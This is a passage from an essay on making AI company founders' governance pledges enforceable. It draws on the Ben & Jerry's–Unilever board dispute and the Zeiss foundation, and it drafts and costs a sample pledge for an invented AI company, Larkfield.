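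In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December, Magnum removed Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, and set term limits that forced out two more directors. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reported that three others would lose their seats unless they completed training, accepted new conditions and signed what the board called an "allegiance pledge". By late January, six of the eight members had gone. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

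On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. The judge ruled that the board's powers are "outlined exhaustively, and they do not include the right to sue" on the company's behalf (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments for themselves, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

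Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026) reported that Cohen called the appointments improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement. The old foundation has lost its funding and office. It will suspend operations on 31 December unless a court rules in its favor, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand.

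The structure lasted more than 20 years, longer than any AI company's governance has, but Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reported that corporate lawyers were asking whether it was ever built to last. The owner held all the shares, and the directors depended on it for money and turned out to have no right to sue on the company's behalf. The owner eventually changed the rules about who could be a director.

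### What to write down

A founder should first give up control of the decisions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a model with dangerous abilities, publishing its weights, weakening the company's safety rules or selling the company. The founder can keep control of prices, hiring and ordinary products without much harm. Listing the decisions works better than using a phrase like "primary responsibility", which invites argument about where the responsibility ends.

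A veto helps, but its holder will eventually need some power over the chief executive too. Unilever kept the right to hire and dismiss the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, so the person who had to carry out the wishes of the Ben & Jerry's board depended on Unilever for the job. The board's former directors allege that Unilever pushed one chief executive out for cooperating with them, while Unilever says he resigned.

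Who appoints the recipients matters at least as much as who they are. Chouinard's family largely oversees itself, the old Ben & Jerry's directors chose their own successors, and elected governments supply the ministers who run the Zeiss foundation. An AI founder could divide the appointments among several bodies that the company doesn't control, so that none can fill a majority of the seats.

The charter should set a date for the transfer, and perhaps an earlier trigger that outsiders can observe, such as the company's valuation but not "AGI". The transfer should also happen without any action by the founder, as when shares lose their extra votes on a set date. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors named candidates but relied on Unilever to elect them, and they allege that it failed to appoint one. Under the Zeiss statute, if the ministers can't act for more than 60 days, their powers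 pass to the council.

Outsiders need the full text of every document that affects the new body's powers, including side contracts. The Zeiss companies, for example, must give each employee a current copy of the statute.

Someone must have the right to sue over a broken promise and be able to afford it. The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement provided both for a few of its promises. It named two people who could jointly enforce the commitments to pay a living wage and keep substantial operations in Vermont, and it required Unilever to pay their reasonable legal fees. Funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was less secure, because after ten years Unilever could stop contributing if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it. A company should fund an enforcer at the start and have no right to take the money back.

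Changing the terms should be difficult but possible, and should require the consent of people who would lose from the change. The terms should also bind anyone who buys the company.

### A sample pledge

Larkfield is an invented AI company worth $50 billion. Its founder owns 13% of the stock in ten-vote shares, which carry about 60% of the votes. The founder might promise the following:

1. On 1 March 2027 Larkfield will issue one special share to the Larkfield Public Trust. From then on, Larkfield needs the approval of five of the Trust's nine trustees before it releases a model that an outside tester rates as high-risk, publishes such a model's weights, or weakens its safety policy.
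2. A citizens' assembly, a group of science academies from three countries and an international consumer association will each appoint three trustees, for a single six-year term. Trustees may have no financial interest in Larkfield.
3. The Trust will elect two of Larkfield's seven directors from 1 March 2027, and four from 1 March 2029. If Larkfield agrees before then to sell shares at a valuation above $75 billion, the Trust will elect four before the sale closes. If one of these seats stays empty for 60 days, a trustee will fill it temporarily.
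4. On 1 March 2030 the founder's ten-vote shares will become one-vote shares, which will cut the founder's votes from 60% to 13%. This will happen earlier if the founder dies or leaves.
5. Larkfield will give the Trust $250 million by 1 March 2027. The Trust may sue Larkfield or the founder, in its own name or on Larkfield's behalf. Any employee may sue within 12 months to set aside a change to these terms.
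6. An independent bank will hold half of the founder's shares until 1 March 2032. If a court finds that the founder deliberately broke these terms, the bank will give the shares to a charity named in advance.
7. The Trust will publish each decision and its reasons within 14 days, without details that would help an attacker. Larkfield will publish every document that affects the Trust's powers.
8. These terms bind any buyer of Larkfield. Changing them takes seven trustees, two thirds of the votes of shareholders other than the founder, and 12 months' public notice.

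Lawyers would need many more pages, but even this version covers all six questions that a pledge has to answer before anyone can check it. The sixth term gives the shares to a charity instead of the Trust because the Trust would have a reason to look for breaches if it stood to receive them.

### Testing it

As before, the founder keeps a promise out of self-interest only if the chance of enforcement times the loss exceeds the gain, or p × L > G. Let G be 4 and L be 6 again, now in billions of dollars.

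Suppose there is a 95% chance that people could recognise a breach of the pledge, a 90% chance that somebody notices it, a 90% chance that the Trust has the power to act, and an 80% chance that it's willing to. Multiplying these makes p about 0.62. For the same words in a blog post, the four chances might be 50%, 60%, 20% and 50%, which makes p 0.03.

| Situation | G | p | L | p × L | Is keeping it worthwhile? |
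|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same words in a blog post | 4 | 0.03 | 6 | 0.2 | No |
| The pledge, without the shares held by the bank | 4 | 0.62 | 6 | 3.7 | No, but close |
| The full pledge | 4 | 0.62 | 9.25 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Larkfield triples in value before the Trust elects most directors | 12 | 0.62 | 15.75 | 9.7 | No |
| Larkfield triples in value afterwards | 4 | 0.62 | 15.75 | 9.7 | Yes |

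Good drafting alone narrowly fails the test. Adding the shares at the bank is enough to pass, because they put $3.25 billion of the founder's own money at risk, and that sum grows with the company. But G grows faster, so in the fourth row the founder would do better to break the promise before the Trust gets its majority. In the last row, we assume that a breach is much less useful to a founder who no longer controls the board, so G is a third as large.

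The same figures explain the $75 billion trigger. If Larkfield's value rises by a multiple m, G becomes 4m and L becomes 6 + 3.25m. Before the handover, the promise holds only while

0.62 × (6 + 3.25m) > 4m

which works out at m below about 1.9, or a valuation of roughly $93 billion. The trigger leaves some margin. It has to take effect before the share sale closes, because one funding round can triple a company's valuation in a day.

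These numbers are invented, and a real founder couldn't measure p to within ten points, but the calculation can still help identify which term matters most. A pledge without the third and sixth terms would look almost as good but be much easier to break.

### What it costs, and what rivals would do

Larkfield's gift to the Trust is half a percent of its value. Investors might also pay less for the shares. If they cut the valuation by 5%, Larkfield would have to sell about 10.5% of itself to raise what 10% would have raised before. Delays could cost more. If the trustees delay two releases a year by a month each, and each delay costs $200 million in sales, Larkfield would lose $400 million in sales a year. The founder also gives up complete job security.

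An AI company would give up far more by copying Abbe exactly. ZEISS states that the foundation may not sell its shares in the two companies, and the statute also bars other investors from buying into them. The companies can sell stakes in their subsidiaries, but an AI company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars could hardly operate under these rules. It can, however, give away votes and still raise money from investors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done with special share classes.

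A founder might accept all these drawbacks and still worry that a less careful rival will win. If Larkfield loses enough customers to that rival, who controls Larkfield may no longer matter.

This objection is much stronger against some terms than others. Electing directors differently, publishing documents and paying for an enforcer don't slow a company's research. ZEISS makes the optics for the machines that print the most advanced AI chips, so foundation ownership hasn't stopped it from competing in a demanding technological field. A founder who accepts limits may also find it easier to recruit people who distrust unlimited founders, as in Myerson's theory. But no foundation-owned company has faced competition as fast and expensive as the race to build AI, so the comparison with ZEISS is limited.

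The veto over releases can slow Larkfield down, and careful drafting can only partly solve that. The commitment could let the trustees approve a release because a rival had already put out something similar. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy had an exception like this, but it left the decision with OpenAI. Leaving it with the Trust means somebody who doesn't profit from the release decides whether what the rival did is a good enough reason. If rivals are reckless enough, the trustees may approve nearly every release, and the public would then need a law that covers every developer.

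### Are trustees any better than founders?

The public can't vote out Larkfield's trustees or its founder. The trustees might be lazy or vain, or use the Trust for a cause of their own. Magnum has accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, so a court rather than the company should decide when a trustee has misbehaved.

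The arrangement can help even if the trustees are no better than the founder. Until 2029 the founder runs Larkfield and the Trust can only refuse certain decisions, so a dangerous release requires two groups with different interests to make the same mistake. Single terms and published reasons limit the damage a bad trustee can do. But once the Trust elects most of the directors, it has real power over the company and nobody outranks it. This is the weakest part of Larkfield's pledge, and the founder could strengthen it by giving a new citizens' assembly the power every six years to dismiss the trustees.

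Rules can also become outdated. A risk rating written in 2027 may be meaningless by 2032, and a veto over releases won't help much if the greatest danger comes from models that a company uses only internally. Fixing who decides is therefore safer than fixing what they must decide. The Zeiss foundation has rewritten much of its statute under Abbe's rule that amendments must respond to changed conditions. In 2004 it turned both businesses into separate stock companies, and in 2024 it added a way to settle disagreements between the ministers. Larkfield's terms could likewise let the trustees extend their veto to new kinds of decisions if the other shareholders agree.

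A government could also capture a public body. The Zeiss foundation survived something worse in 1948, when the authorities in eastern Germany expropriated its companies in Jena. It survived because it could move its legal seat to the western town of Heidenheim, while Zeiss and Schott set up in other western towns. After reunification in 1990, the two companies absorbed significant parts of the old Jena businesses.

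Larkfield's three appointing bodies give it some protection against government capture. A government that captured one of them would control three trustees and would need two more to approve or block a release. Limiting a body's power to a veto also helps, because a government that captured that body could hold up a product to extract favors but couldn't make Larkfield build a surveillance system.

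A Trust that elected most of the board could choose directors who would obey the government. A founder who worries more about governments than about future chief executives might therefore leave the Trust with its veto and two board seats, and let ordinary shareholders elect the other directors once the ten-vote shares expire. Shareholders would care more about profit than the trustees would, but thousands of them in many countries would be harder for a government to capture than nine trustees.
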